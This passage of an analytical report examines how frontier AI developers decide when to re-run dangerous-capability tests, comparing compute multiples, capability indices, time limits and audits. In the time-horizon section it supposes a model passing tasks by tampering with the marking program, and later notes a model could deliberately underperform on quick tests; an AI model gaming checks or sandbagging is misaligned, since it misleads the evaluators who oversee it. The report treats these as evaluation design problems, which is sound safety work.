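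*Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), a Russian news report citing Quartz, said in August 2026 that Google was moving a 90-person team from Google DeepMind to Global Affairs, the division responsible for lobbying and public policy. The team assesses Google's models for risks, including those from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Several members worried that they would lose independence and access to the developers. Helen King, the vice-president who leads the team, said that its work would not change and that it would keep its staff numbers, computing resources and access to Google DeepMind.

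## Does training compute still show when a model has become more dangerous?

Of the three companies, OpenAI came closest to giving a technical reason for dropping its compute multiple. It wrote in April 2025 that its models no longer always needed a major new training run to improve, which makes raw training compute a poor guide to when a model needs new tests. The companies had set their multiples in effective compute, though, which is supposed to count better methods as well as bigger runs and so can, in principle, register many of the newer gains. But researchers don't agree on how to measure effective compute, and their estimates of how fast it grows differ widely.

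### How ability rises without more pretraining

Developers can make a model more capable after pretraining by fine-tuning it, now often with reinforcement learning, by letting it do more computation on each question, or by giving it tools and scaffolding. They can also distil a larger model's abilities into a smaller one.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures such gains in a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a developer trains a model with compute C, adds an enhancement and records the model's score on a benchmark (a standard test). The researchers then estimate C′, the compute it would take to train a model that gets the same score without the enhancement. The compute-equivalent gain is C′ ÷ C. For example, Toolformer was a fairly small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine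 and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks, though GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 20x.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use several tools (Toolformer) | More than 20x on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
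| Fine-tuning to use a web browser (WebGPT) | More than 13x on question answering | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | More than 9x on many benchmarks | None | 10x |
| Scaffolding that turns the model into an agent | More than 10x on a coding benchmark | None | About 80x |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26x on a maths benchmark | About 0.05% | 200x |
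| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10x on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed were worth more than a 5x increase in training compute. One cheap improvement could therefore improve a model as much as the 4x increase after which Anthropic had promised to test again. But the researchers ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single figure. The gains were also often narrow. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions was worth more than a 3,900x increase in training compute on tests of following instructions, but nothing on many other language benchmarks.

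A gain too narrow to justify treating a model as 20 times bigger can still justify a test for dangerous capabilities, because the danger may be just as narrow. One of the paper's examples is a model connected to robotic equipment that synthesises chemicals.

These figures describe models from 2023 and earlier, when post-training took little compute. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that most developers had been using about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, developers found ways to train models to reason that made extra post-training much more useful. With these methods, a model could match an older one's performance after roughly a tenth of the pretraining.

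As a result, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding, although OpenAI had very likely used less compute to train it. The compute comparison is an outside estimate and covers only the final training run, not the experiments that led up to it. If the estimate is right, a trigger based on raw compute would not have required testing GPT-5, however small the multiple. OpenAI's rule at the time did require testing, because GPT-5 was a new frontier model that the company planned to release.

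Epoch AI did not expect this pattern to last. One estimate it cites had developers increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of the pretraining budget would match it within eight months, and further growth would then require much more total compute. Epoch AI therefore expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Total training compute, including post-training, may become more informative again as post-training grows, though pretraining compute alone will not.

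Computation at answer time is harder to fit into any measure of training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, cites research suggesting that ten times more computation at answer time often helps as much as 3 to 10 times more pretraining. On those figures, using 4 to 16 times more computation per answer helps as much as 4 times more pretraining. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, similarly estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more than the most economical amount at answer time usually reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100.

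The exchange has limits. Ord notes that many techniques reach a plateau where more computation doesn't help, though developers were quickly finding ways to raise it. The gains are also largest on problems with checkable answers and many steps, such as maths, programming and probably much of hacking.

Answer-time computation depends on how someone uses a model. A customer with a large budget can increase it long after release, even if the developer changes nothing. Rules that require new tests when the model changes won't trigger one in this case, so the developer has to allow for the increase in the original test by giving the model as much computation as a well-funded attacker could afford.

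Distillation is less of a problem for a company's own testing schedule. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a post expressing its author's personal views, gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. Anyone who looked only at the student's training compute would badly underestimate its capabilities. But the teacher already had them, so a developer that had tested the teacher would know roughly what to expect. The risk is greater when the teacher is an internal model that the developer hasn't tested, or when the student learns from another company's model.

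### Why effective compute is hard to measure

The companies could have dealt with some of these gains by measuring effective compute from a model's performance, as Anthropic planned to do from October 2024. A developer must then choose which performance to measure, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes the trade-off. Test loss changes smoothly with compute and is fairly easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to what a model can do in the world. Scores on practical tasks are closer to the risk, but they can jump suddenly and are easier to manipulate. Heim and Koessler warned that effective compute can look like a comprehensive measure of risk, even though it is only as good a guide as the performance measure behind it.

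The developer must also decide when to measure and what help to allow. In Davidson and colleagues' survey, step-by-step prompting improved results on many benchmarks as much as increasing training compute by more than 9x would. If a company tested its last model without that technique and tests the new one with it, the new model may appear to have passed a 4x trigger even if the underlying model is no better. If the company never allows the technique, it will miss a real gain that every user can get for free. It therefore has to test both models with the best available methods, and retest the old one whenever those methods improve.

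Multiplying raw compute by a single algorithmic gain also assumes that a better method helps by the same factor at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments in which the factor changed with scale. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. According to the Epoch AI post, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a run of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient in one of 3 × 10^16.

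This matters because developers usually test new methods on small models. If a method is worth 1.5x in a small trial and 4x in a full run, a company that relies on the trial will judge its new model to be well below a 4x trigger that it has already reached. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* likewise found that some improvements help little, or even hurt performance, until developers use them at a large scale.

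The evidence on scale depends on a large extrapolation. The experiments used at most about 10^18 operations, and the researchers extended the results to 10^23, which is 100,000 times more. On that extrapolation, the total gain since the LSTM exceeds 20,000x, but nobody knows whether the trend holds that far. A developer measuring effective compute at the frontier has the same problem, since it also has to guess how its old methods would have performed in a run that it never did.

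Distillation complicates the definition too. As the Epoch AI post points out, a company can use a strong model to train a weaker one with far less compute, and the saving looks like an algorithmic gain. But the company can't necessarily use distillation to build a model stronger than the original. The calculation would then show a large rise in effective compute even if the company couldn't build a more capable model than before.

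### How long a 4x rise takes

Because these measurements are difficult, published estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. They express progress as the factor, g, by which the compute needed for a given level of performance falls each year. If training compute grows 5x a year, effective compute grows by a factor of 5g a year, and a 4x trigger would require tests every 12 × log 4 ÷ log(5g) months.

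| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Growth in effective compute, with 5x from raw compute | Months for a 4x rise |
|---|---|---|
| 3x a year (pretraining, 2012–2023) | 15x a year | 6.1 |
| 6x a year (mostly pretraining, more recent models) | 30x a year | 4.9 |
| 16x a year (catching up, median) | 80x a year | 3.8 |
| 60x a year (catching up, weighted average) | 300x a year | 2.9 |

The lowest figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed over 200 evaluations of how well models predicted text. It found that the compute needed for a given result had halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of roughly 3x a year. The confidence interval for the halving time was about 5 to 14 months. The Epoch AI post gives a wider interval, recalculated with updated data, of 1.5x to 64x a year.

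The 6x figure is the main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which measured progress by combining many benchmarks. According to the Epoch AI post, the range across model families is 2x to 50x, and two other methods in the same study gave central estimates of 10x and 20x.

The two highest figures measure catch-up progress, which is how quickly the least compute needed to reach a level of ability falls once some model has reached it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examines this rate. It was written by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of catastrophic risks from AI. Catch-up progress includes the benefits of distillation and of knowing that a result is possible. A trigger at a leading company depends on progress at the frontier, where there is no stronger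 model to copy, so the last two rows probably overstate how often a leading developer would have to test.

Scher's method also gave very uneven results, with a yearly improvement of about 2x at one level of ability and almost 30,000x at another. A commenter on the full LessWrong post argued that this spread showed the method was unreliable, and blamed two models that had used a lot of compute inefficiently, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. When Scher removed both, the 57x figure (which he had rounded to 60x) fell to 44x, while the median stayed at 16x. The commenter withdrew the claim about the two models but still thought the results overstated progress, partly because newer developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks. Scher's overall estimate was 20x, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2x and 200x.

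The Epoch AI post, whose writer worked on some of these studies, gives a guess of about 10x a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. A 4x rise takes about seven months at 10x a year, two years at 2x, and a little over four months at 50x.

The calculation also assumes that raw compute grows smoothly by 5x a year. That is Epoch AI's figure for the models that use the most compute, which are not always the most capable. Epoch AI found that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. A threefold rise over that period is about 1.6x a year. With another 3x a year from algorithms, effective compute would take nearly 11 months to rise 4x.

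Anthropic's October 2024 rule required tests after a 4x rise in effective compute or after six months. Assuming compute grows 5x a year, the 4x condition would require tests sooner on average if algorithmic gains exceeded 3.2x a year, and the six-month limit would if they were lower. Published estimates fall on both sides of 3.2x, so an outsider could not have worked out which condition mattered more. This uncertainty is also a good argument for having a time limit, which works the same way whatever the rate of progress.

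### The case for a compute number as a minimum

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, makes the best-known case against relying on compute. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. They still defend compute as a first filter for picking out models that deserve closer study, and they think Hooker paid too little attention to this limited role.

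Both works mainly concern legal thresholds, which are fixed amounts of raw compute and become outdated as methods improve. That part of Hooker's criticism doesn't apply to the companies' triggers, which are multiples of the last tested model's effective compute and so adjust as methods improve. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer that draws on Hooker's essay, recommends dynamic thresholds over static ones. Cohere is an AI developer, and Hooker led its research lab.

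Hooker's point about prediction applies more directly. The same problem led Anthropic to abandon its 6x safety buffer in 2024. Setting a trigger for testing requires much less foresight, because the company only has to believe that a model with four times the effective compute might be different enough to be worth checking.

Heim and Koessler recommended against using effective compute in regulation, because outsiders would struggle to assess it, but considered it suitable for use inside companies. They gave the example of deciding when to test models under safety policies, and cited the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. So the leading defenders of compute thresholds supported roughly what the three companies were doing at the time.

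The growth of post-training has undermined part of their reasoning. They advised regulators to count only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much. Their prediction that post-training would not let a model skip several generations of scaling is better supported. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning methods gave a compute saving of about 10x, while OpenAI had historically increased training compute about 100x with each numbered generation of GPT, so even this large gain was equivalent to only about half a generation.

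Later writers have mostly settled on a limited role for compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging view that training-compute thresholds are still useful for preliminary screening but aren't enough for a complete system of regulation. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that compute, capability and risk thresholds serve different purposes, and that compute should not be used to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. An evaluation trigger has a more limited use, because it only determines when to test a model.

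Raw compute has an advantage over any measure of performance because developers know it before training starts. Large runs are expensive, so companies plan them carefully and can schedule tests partway through before seeing any results. Staff who want to avoid a delay would also find it harder to dispute how many operations the chips have performed than whether a half-trained model is "significantly" better. A compute threshold would be most useful for deciding when to test during training, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind now leave largely to their own judgment.

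However, the compute threshold has to serve only as a minimum requirement for testing. GPT-5 shows that a compute trigger can miss an important advance, and companies have good reason to order tests that no number requires. Anthropic's October 2024 clause did more than set a minimum. It normally excused a model that met neither condition from further testing. A measure known to miss some advances is a poor basis for telling staff they can stop testing. Anthropic could have removed that exemption and kept the 4x trigger.

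### Could a capability score be the number instead?

If post-training and tools make compute less informative, a company could measure improvement directly and repeat its dangerous-capability tests when a model's benchmark score had risen by a set amount. No single benchmark would work for long. A model that scores 98% can barely raise its score, however much better it becomes, and two models of quite different ability may both score 0% on a very hard test.

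Ho and colleagues' *Rosetta Stone* paper offers a way round this. It places models and benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The formula is:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting all the scores together lets the researchers compare two models that never took the same test. Epoch AI uses this approach, with rescaled numbers, for its Epoch Capabilities Index. Google DeepMind, which had dropped its own compute multiple in February 2025, funded the research, and two of its staff co-wrote the paper.

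A capability score would have shown the advance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 that raw compute did not. GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 on the paper's scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best available models had been improving by about 0.55 units a year, so the difference is about a year's progress.

By the same figures, if effective compute grows 30x a year while capability grows 0.55 units, the old trigger of a 4x rise in effective compute corresponds to roughly 0.22 units of capability. Under that trigger, OpenAI would have had to test o3 (2.51) if the last model it had tested was o1 (2.28), but not GPT-5, which was only 0.14 above o3. Any fixed step can miss a model that people would expect a company to test, so a capability trigger would also need to be a minimum requirement.

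Using the scale to trigger new tests raises technical problems. Its units are arbitrary, and the researchers set them by reference to one old benchmark. Earlier scores can change when the researchers refit the scale with new data, so a company would have to state which version it was using to keep its trigger from shifting unintentionally. Scores for the newest models may also depend on difficult benchmarks that few models have done well on, and the researchers think they have probably overestimated how difficult those are. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) considers this way of combining benchmarks very successful, but warns that many existing benchmarks are rapidly reaching their limits and calls for private ones.

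A larger problem is that a single number doesn't show differences between skills. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images. A model could improve sharply at virology while its overall score barely changed. Effective compute has the same problem when a company averages it over several subjects.

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret than the capability scale. It is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. A company could promise to test whenever the horizon doubled. The two measures mostly agree. In Ho and colleagues' data, capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. On their fitted line, the horizon doubles with each rise of about 0.19 units on the capability scale, so a doubling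 would trigger tests slightly sooner than the 0.22-unit rise above.

But METR is running out of tasks that are long enough. In May 2026, METR said in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. A company can't use these tasks to tell reliably whether a horizon has doubled from 16 hours to 32. Building longer tasks is slow because people have to do them first to establish how long they take.

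The result also depends on how testers score cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person eight hours. It solves four properly and passes two more by tampering with the program that marks its work. If the testers count those two as successes, the model passes 60% of the tasks and its 50% horizon is longer than eight hours. If they count them as failures, it passes 40% and its horizon is shorter than eight hours. Testers have reasons for either choice, since tampering doesn't show that the model can do the task, but the ability to tamper may itself be dangerous. A company would need to choose the rule before it saw the results.

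Companies could avoid some of these problems by using scores from quick tests of dangerous skills, such as OpenAI's automated tests. A company that ran these tests on every version of a model would need a threshold only for deciding when to start slower evaluations. A published threshold score in biology or hacking could be a more direct trigger for those evaluations than any multiple of compute. The quick tests could still miss a skill, and a model could deliberately underperform on them. Also requiring the slower evaluations above a compute threshold would catch some of those cases, because underperforming doesn't change how much compute was used to train the model.

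## Could outsiders check the old numbers, and can they check the new standards?

Outsiders could only partly check whether companies followed the old evaluation triggers. The compute multiples made it fairly clear what would break a testing rule, but only the companies had the measurements needed to tell whether that had happened. So the public already had to take some of this on trust before SaferAI complained, in October 2024, that it now had to trust Anthropic.

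### What a breach would look like

| Trigger | Who measures it | Can outsiders see the measurement? | What a breach would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 4x in effective compute (2023–2026) | Anthropic | Only if Anthropic discloses it | A far larger model with no new tests |
| Anthropic: three months, later six (2023–2026) | Anyone who has the dates | Only if Anthropic dates its tests | Too long a gap between rounds |
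| OpenAI: more than 2x in effective compute (2023–2025) | OpenAI | Only if OpenAI discloses it | A far larger model with no new tests |
| Google DeepMind: 6x in effective compute (2024–2025) | Google DeepMind | Only if Google DeepMind discloses it | No clear breach, since the figure was an aim |
| Anthropic: Risk Report every three to six months (from 2026) | Anyone | Yes | No new report after six months |
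| Anthropic: "significantly more capable" (from 2026) | Anthropic | In part, from public benchmarks | A much better model with no published analysis |
| OpenAI: frontier models planned for release (from 2025) | OpenAI decides which models count | The release is public | A release with no published results, unless OpenAI says the model doesn't count |
| Google DeepMind: first external release of a new frontier model (from 2025) | Google decides which models count | The release is public | Hard to see, since version 3.0 has no promise to publish results |

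Time limits are the easiest to check, but an outsider needs to know when the tests took place, and release dates alone don't show that. The public knows that Anthropic once overran its three-month limit because Anthropic said so. From October 2024, the limit covered only when a round of tests should begin, so even if Anthropic had announced nothing for seven months, an outsider couldn't have been sure that it was late.

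Anthropic's current deadline is the easiest trigger in the table to check without the company's help. Anthropic has to publish a Risk Report at least every six months, so anyone can see when one is overdue. But readers can tell whether Anthropic ran new tests for a report only if the report gives the dates of its results.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind now tie testing to releases, which outsiders can see, but outsiders still have to find out whether the tests took place. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI promised to publish the scope of its testing, the results in each category and its reasons for deploying, but only for "major deployments" and with redactions where necessary. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman called this promise nice, but he expected OpenAI to keep sharing what it already shared, which he thought inadequate.

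Google DeepMind made no such promise in version 3.0. It said only that it aimed to inform government authorities if a model reached a critical level and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. The testing rule is firmer than its 2024 rule, but outsiders have no dependable way to check whether the company follows it. If Google released a new frontier model and published nothing about its tests, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had skipped the assessment or kept the results to itself.

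### What outside estimates can establish

Outsiders could partly check effective compute. Epoch AI and others estimate the raw compute behind many released models. If a company's new methods are at least as good as its old ones, its effective compute must have grown at least as much as its raw compute. So an outsider who could show that raw compute had risen more than fourfold could also show that a 4x trigger had required tests.

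Errors in the estimates make this check difficult. Suppose each estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. A new model that appears to have taken 10x as much compute as the old one may have taken only 2.5x as much, because the old model's true figure could be twice the estimate and the new model's half. An apparent 10x rise would therefore be enough to show that a 2x trigger had applied, but not a 4x or 6x trigger. To be sure of a 4x rise, an outsider would need to see an apparent rise of 16x, and for a 6x rise, 24x.

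Jumps of that size do happen between generations of models, but a company is least likely to skip testing on a new generation. The smaller upgrades are the doubtful cases, and outside estimates are too rough to settle them. Outside estimates also can't show that a company kept to the rule. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, but that doesn't show how far GPT-5's effective compute had risen. An outside estimate also wouldn't show whether a company had stopped to test at 4x during a training run, as Anthropic promised in 2023.

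Anthropic made its multiple harder to check in October 2024, when it kept the 4x but began to define effective compute by performance on a weighted mix of datasets. Even someone who knew how many operations had gone into each model could no longer calculate the official figure without the datasets and weights. Anthropic removed the multiple sixteen months later.

Under the new standards, anyone can compare a released model with its predecessor on public benchmarks, but there is no published figure for how large a gain has to be to count as "significant" or "material". If Anthropic released a model that beat its last one by as much as GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5, and published no analysis, critics would have good evidence that it should have. Anthropic could still reply that it had not judged the difference significant, and nothing in the policy would settle the argument. For models that only staff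 use, critics wouldn't have the benchmark scores either.

A number tied to tests that outsiders can see would avoid both problems, and xAI briefly had something like one. Its draft framework, published in February 2025, included specific capability thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) reports that xAI's Grok 4 model, released that July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity evaluations. The final framework, published in August, left those thresholds out. They weren't evaluation triggers, and the draft wasn't binding. But outsiders could see that the model had exceeded the thresholds and that xAI had then removed them, which they couldn't have seen with a private measure of effective compute.

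### What particular releases show

Claude Opus 4.1 is a useful test of Anthropic's "notably more capable" standard because its version number was only slightly higher than its predecessor's, and the standard still included both of its numerical thresholds. Anthropic released it in August 2025. Claude Opus 4 had come out in May, about a week after version 2.2 of the policy took effect. An outsider could tell from the dates alone that the six-month limit, counted from Opus 4, was still months away.

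To check the remaining condition, the 4x threshold, an outsider would have needed Anthropic's measurement of how far Opus 4.1 had advanced, along with the datasets and weights behind it. If Anthropic had stated only that the model fell below 4x, readers would have known how it applied its rule, but not whether it had measured correctly. The statement would still have been useful because, unlike the opinion that a model is not significantly better, it is a specific factual claim that could later turn out to be wrong.

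OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. The Beta framework, which was still in force, required new tests if a model had more than twice the effective compute of the last model OpenAI had tested, whether or not OpenAI called it a frontier model. But OpenAI had never defined effective compute, so outsiders could not use the 2x threshold to challenge the decision. Critics instead disputed OpenAI's use of the word "frontier".

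The missing system card for GPT-4.1 shows that having a number in the framework gave the public very little help when it should have been most useful. It doesn't show that OpenAI ran no dangerous-capability tests on the model, since a company can test a model without publishing anything, or that the 2x rule had required such tests. OpenAI's current rule would have allowed the same defence, since it covers every "frontier model" that the company plans to release.

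A promise to publish is easier to enforce. xAI had committed in its framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, which Stelling and colleagues cite as a failure to follow through. Outsiders could notice this by looking for a document xAI had said it would provide, without measuring anything.

### How SaferAI graded the rules on testing

Stelling and colleagues, all at SaferAI when they did the work, have made the most detailed outside comparison of how often the companies promise to test. They graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Each criterion has a checklist and a score from 0% to 100%. One researcher scored three of the four areas, another scored the fourth, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency.

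They graded only the frameworks, not system cards or research papers, because they regard a framework as a formal commitment and a system card as a record of what happened once. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". They used version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, from May 2025, OpenAI's April 2025 rewrite, and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's, from September 2025.

| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
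|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of testing | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Allowance for post-training gains | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Effort to draw out a model's full abilities | 75% | 90% | 50% |
| Outside vetting of test methods | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Outside replication of tests | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| Sharing results with those affected | 90% | 75% | 50% |
| External auditors | 75% | 50% | 10% |
| Overall score, all 65 criteria | 34% | 33% | 20% |

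To score well on frequency, a company had to promise to repeat its tests both after a set time and after a set rise in effective compute, and to justify the schedule. Anthropic got 100% for its 4x and six-month conditions, the only perfect score among the study's 780. Naver got 90% with its three-month and sixfold conditions, and Microsoft got 75% for promising to test again at least every six months. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less.

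Google DeepMind got its 10% for testing new models at their first external release and later versions after a material improvement. Stelling and colleagues objected that the testing schedule shouldn't depend on the company noticing a jump in capability, because by then the jump may be larger than the company's safeguards can handle. Testing at regular intervals avoids this problem. Their objection is probably the strongest argument against triggers based on judgment, and it applies equally to Anthropic's current standard.

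Some of the marks are hard to defend. OpenAI got no marks because its framework doesn't mention testing by growth in effective compute. But the criterion also covers time, and OpenAI's rule of testing each covered release is at least as definite as the rule that earned Google DeepMind 10%. Anthropic's full marks also look generous, because the criterion requires clear reasons for the chosen frequency. Anthropic explained the move to six months but never explained why it chose a multiple of 4x.

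The scores also don't measure whether anyone could check the rule. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assessed whether a company describes a process, not how good the process is. Anthropic therefore got the highest mark in the study for a condition that depended on its own undisclosed choice of datasets. The mark is good evidence that Anthropic had the most specific written rule, but not that outsiders could tell whether Anthropic followed it.

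The companies could earn credit on post-training gains by explaining how their tests account for them, or by stating a safety margin and justifying its size with forecasts. The margin should allow for reasoning models in particular. Anthropic promised a margin in case someone stole a model or improved it with Anthropic's own fine-tuning service, but it counted only widely accessible techniques and didn't explain why it ignored the rest. OpenAI wrote that its assessments incorporate uncertainty about these gains, and Google DeepMind referred to its safety buffer. None of the three gave the size of its margin, so outsiders can't judge whether it is large enough to cover gains made between tests.

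Testing frequency makes up only 1.25% of the total score. It is a quarter of the score for monitoring capabilities, which is 40% of one half of one of the four areas. But if Anthropic had scored nothing for frequency, it would have tied with OpenAI for first place instead of winning outright. Frequency also accounts for nearly all of Anthropic's lead in capability monitoring, where Anthropic scored 64% and OpenAI scored 36%. Without its frequency points, Anthropic would have scored 39%.

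In February 2026, after the assessment had closed, Anthropic replaced the framework that earned these marks. Stelling and colleagues noted the change but did not grade version 3.0. On their criterion, Anthropic would clearly lose marks for the missing compute figure but could keep some for the regular Risk Reports. They credited Anthropic with publishing extensive reasons for the revision, and contrasted this with changes by xAI and Google DeepMind that lacked a clear justification. When a company weakens a rule without saying why, outsiders can't tell whether it learned something or just wanted more freedom.

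The study has two other weaknesses. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati AI company that came third, though the study discloses this. The study's profile of Google DeepMind praises the company for naming three internal councils, but elsewhere the study finds that version 3.0 of the company's framework removed their names. Neither problem affects the scores for testing frequency.

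An assessment that looks at what companies do can rank them differently. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes an AI Safety Index that covers 33 indicators in six areas, well beyond the text of the frameworks. The index rates Google DeepMind above Meta, whereas SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead, at 21% to 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments, since other assessments also give credit for things like safety research and model cards. Google DeepMind seems, roughly, to publish a good deal about its models while promising little in advance.

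### Would the rules bind a sceptic?

A safety policy passes the "LeCun test" if its wording would make a company behave safely even if the people in charge thought the risk was nonsense. The test is named after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher well known for dismissing warnings of catastrophe. It disregards the good intentions of whoever wrote the policy, because someone else might apply it differently. Stein-Perlman had this test in mind when he objected to Anthropic's use of the word "routinely" in October 2024.

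For a sceptic running Anthropic under version 2.2, the six-month limit would have been the hardest part of the trigger to avoid. The 4x condition would have been much easier to avoid, because the sceptic could have measured effective compute rarely, or chosen datasets on which the new model had improved least, without breaking any explicit rule. At OpenAI under the Beta, a sceptic could have chosen whichever definition of effective compute gave the lowest figure.

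Under Anthropic's current policy, the same person could decide that no new model was significantly more capable than the last, but they would still have to publish a Risk Report every six months, and a thin or repetitive report would be embarrassing. At OpenAI, they could decline to call a model "frontier". At Google, they would have to assess a new frontier model before its general release, but could then judge every later improvement immaterial.

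The calendar limits do best on this test, and the multiples do only somewhat better than the words that replaced them. The multiples would have done much better if the companies had fixed their method of measurement in advance and published it. None of the rules would stop someone who thinks the exercise is pointless from running poor tests on time, with easy questions and little effort to draw out what the model can do.

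Stein-Perlman also applied the LeCun test to the security standard in Anthropic's October 2024 policy, which replaced the old policy's list of particular measures with aims and methods of validation. He first thought it "very far from passing". Another participant in the discussion replied that the new standard was more specific where it mattered most, because Anthropic now named the kinds of attacker it had to keep out and explained how it would check its defences. The participant agreed that the standard failed the test, but attributed the failure to imprecise guidance on auditing.

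Stein-Perlman then changed his mind. He still wished companies could make strong, specific promises, but decided that nobody yet knew which safeguards were best to focus on, so committing to particular ones would waste resources. He now preferred commitments about the process for choosing and checking safeguards, and added that strong versions of these require external auditing.

His argument is convincing for security. A measure that looks sensible today may be useless against next year's attacks, but a company that has promised it must still maintain it. Like Karnofsky's case against fixed commitments, the argument is weaker for evaluation triggers, because a badly chosen date or multiple wastes much less effort than the wrong defences. A company can also promise to run tests without knowing which ones will be best in a year's time.

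### Whether auditors could do the checking

A company that doesn't want to publish its training compute or datasets could show them to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, and the auditor could then report whether the company had tested on time. Stelling and colleagues accept that audits can hold a company to account even when its public promises are loose, because an auditor looks at what the company does. For some criteria, they gave credit for outside verification in place of a firm commitment.

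Audits work better alongside a numerical trigger than as a replacement for one, because an auditor needs something to check against. With a 4x trigger, the auditor could check the measurement records, confirm that the company had not changed its datasets or weights after seeing the results, and compare the date a model passed 4x with the date testing began. With "significantly more capable", the auditor could confirm that someone had made the decision and written down the reasons. But to say that the decision was wrong, the auditor would have to substitute their own judgment for the company's.

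Under version 2.2, Anthropic committed to outside reviews of its compliance about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic a lower score because such a reviewer wouldn't assess whether the safeguards worked. But for the evaluation trigger, a procedural review was almost exactly what an outsider would want, because whether Anthropic measured a model, found a 4x rise and started its tests is a question of procedure. A procedural reviewer has much less to check once the trigger is a matter of opinion.

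OpenAI has withdrawn most of the outside checking it promised in the 2023 Beta. It had said that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluation results by reproducing them or reviewing the methods. In version 2, outside evaluation takes place "if we deem that a deployment warrants" it. Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the new wording "weaker but more honest" because, he said, OpenAI had ignored the old commitment. Even if OpenAI had kept that commitment, the audits would have checked whether the results were accurate, not whether OpenAI had run the tests at each doubling of effective compute.

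Google DeepMind has promised the least. It wrote in version 3.0 that it might involve outside experts or evaluators where appropriate, and Stelling and colleagues gave it 10% for external audit.

In October 2024, people disagreed about whether anyone could carry out such audits. An Anthropic employee said he knew of no third party able to do a strong audit, and pointed out that METR had publicly denied having that role. He thought outside audits were not a real option for the time being, so their absence didn't reflect a lack of ambition at Anthropic. Stein-Perlman replied that METR had wanted to try auditing but had worked under confidentiality agreements and without enough access for a proper evaluation. He said Anthropic could give METR earlier and better access and let it publish what it found.

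A METR employee largely agreed with Stein-Perlman. METR was short of staff and couldn't promise thorough evaluations of every leading company's models at short notice. But the employee thought companies' unwillingness to give access was a bigger obstacle than METR's capacity, especially for less laborious work such as checking a list of good practices or placing a METR employee inside a company to observe its procedures. Checking an evaluation trigger is closer to this lighter work than to running a full set of tests. The auditor has to establish when the company tested and what prompted it to, but doesn't have to run the biology and hacking tests.

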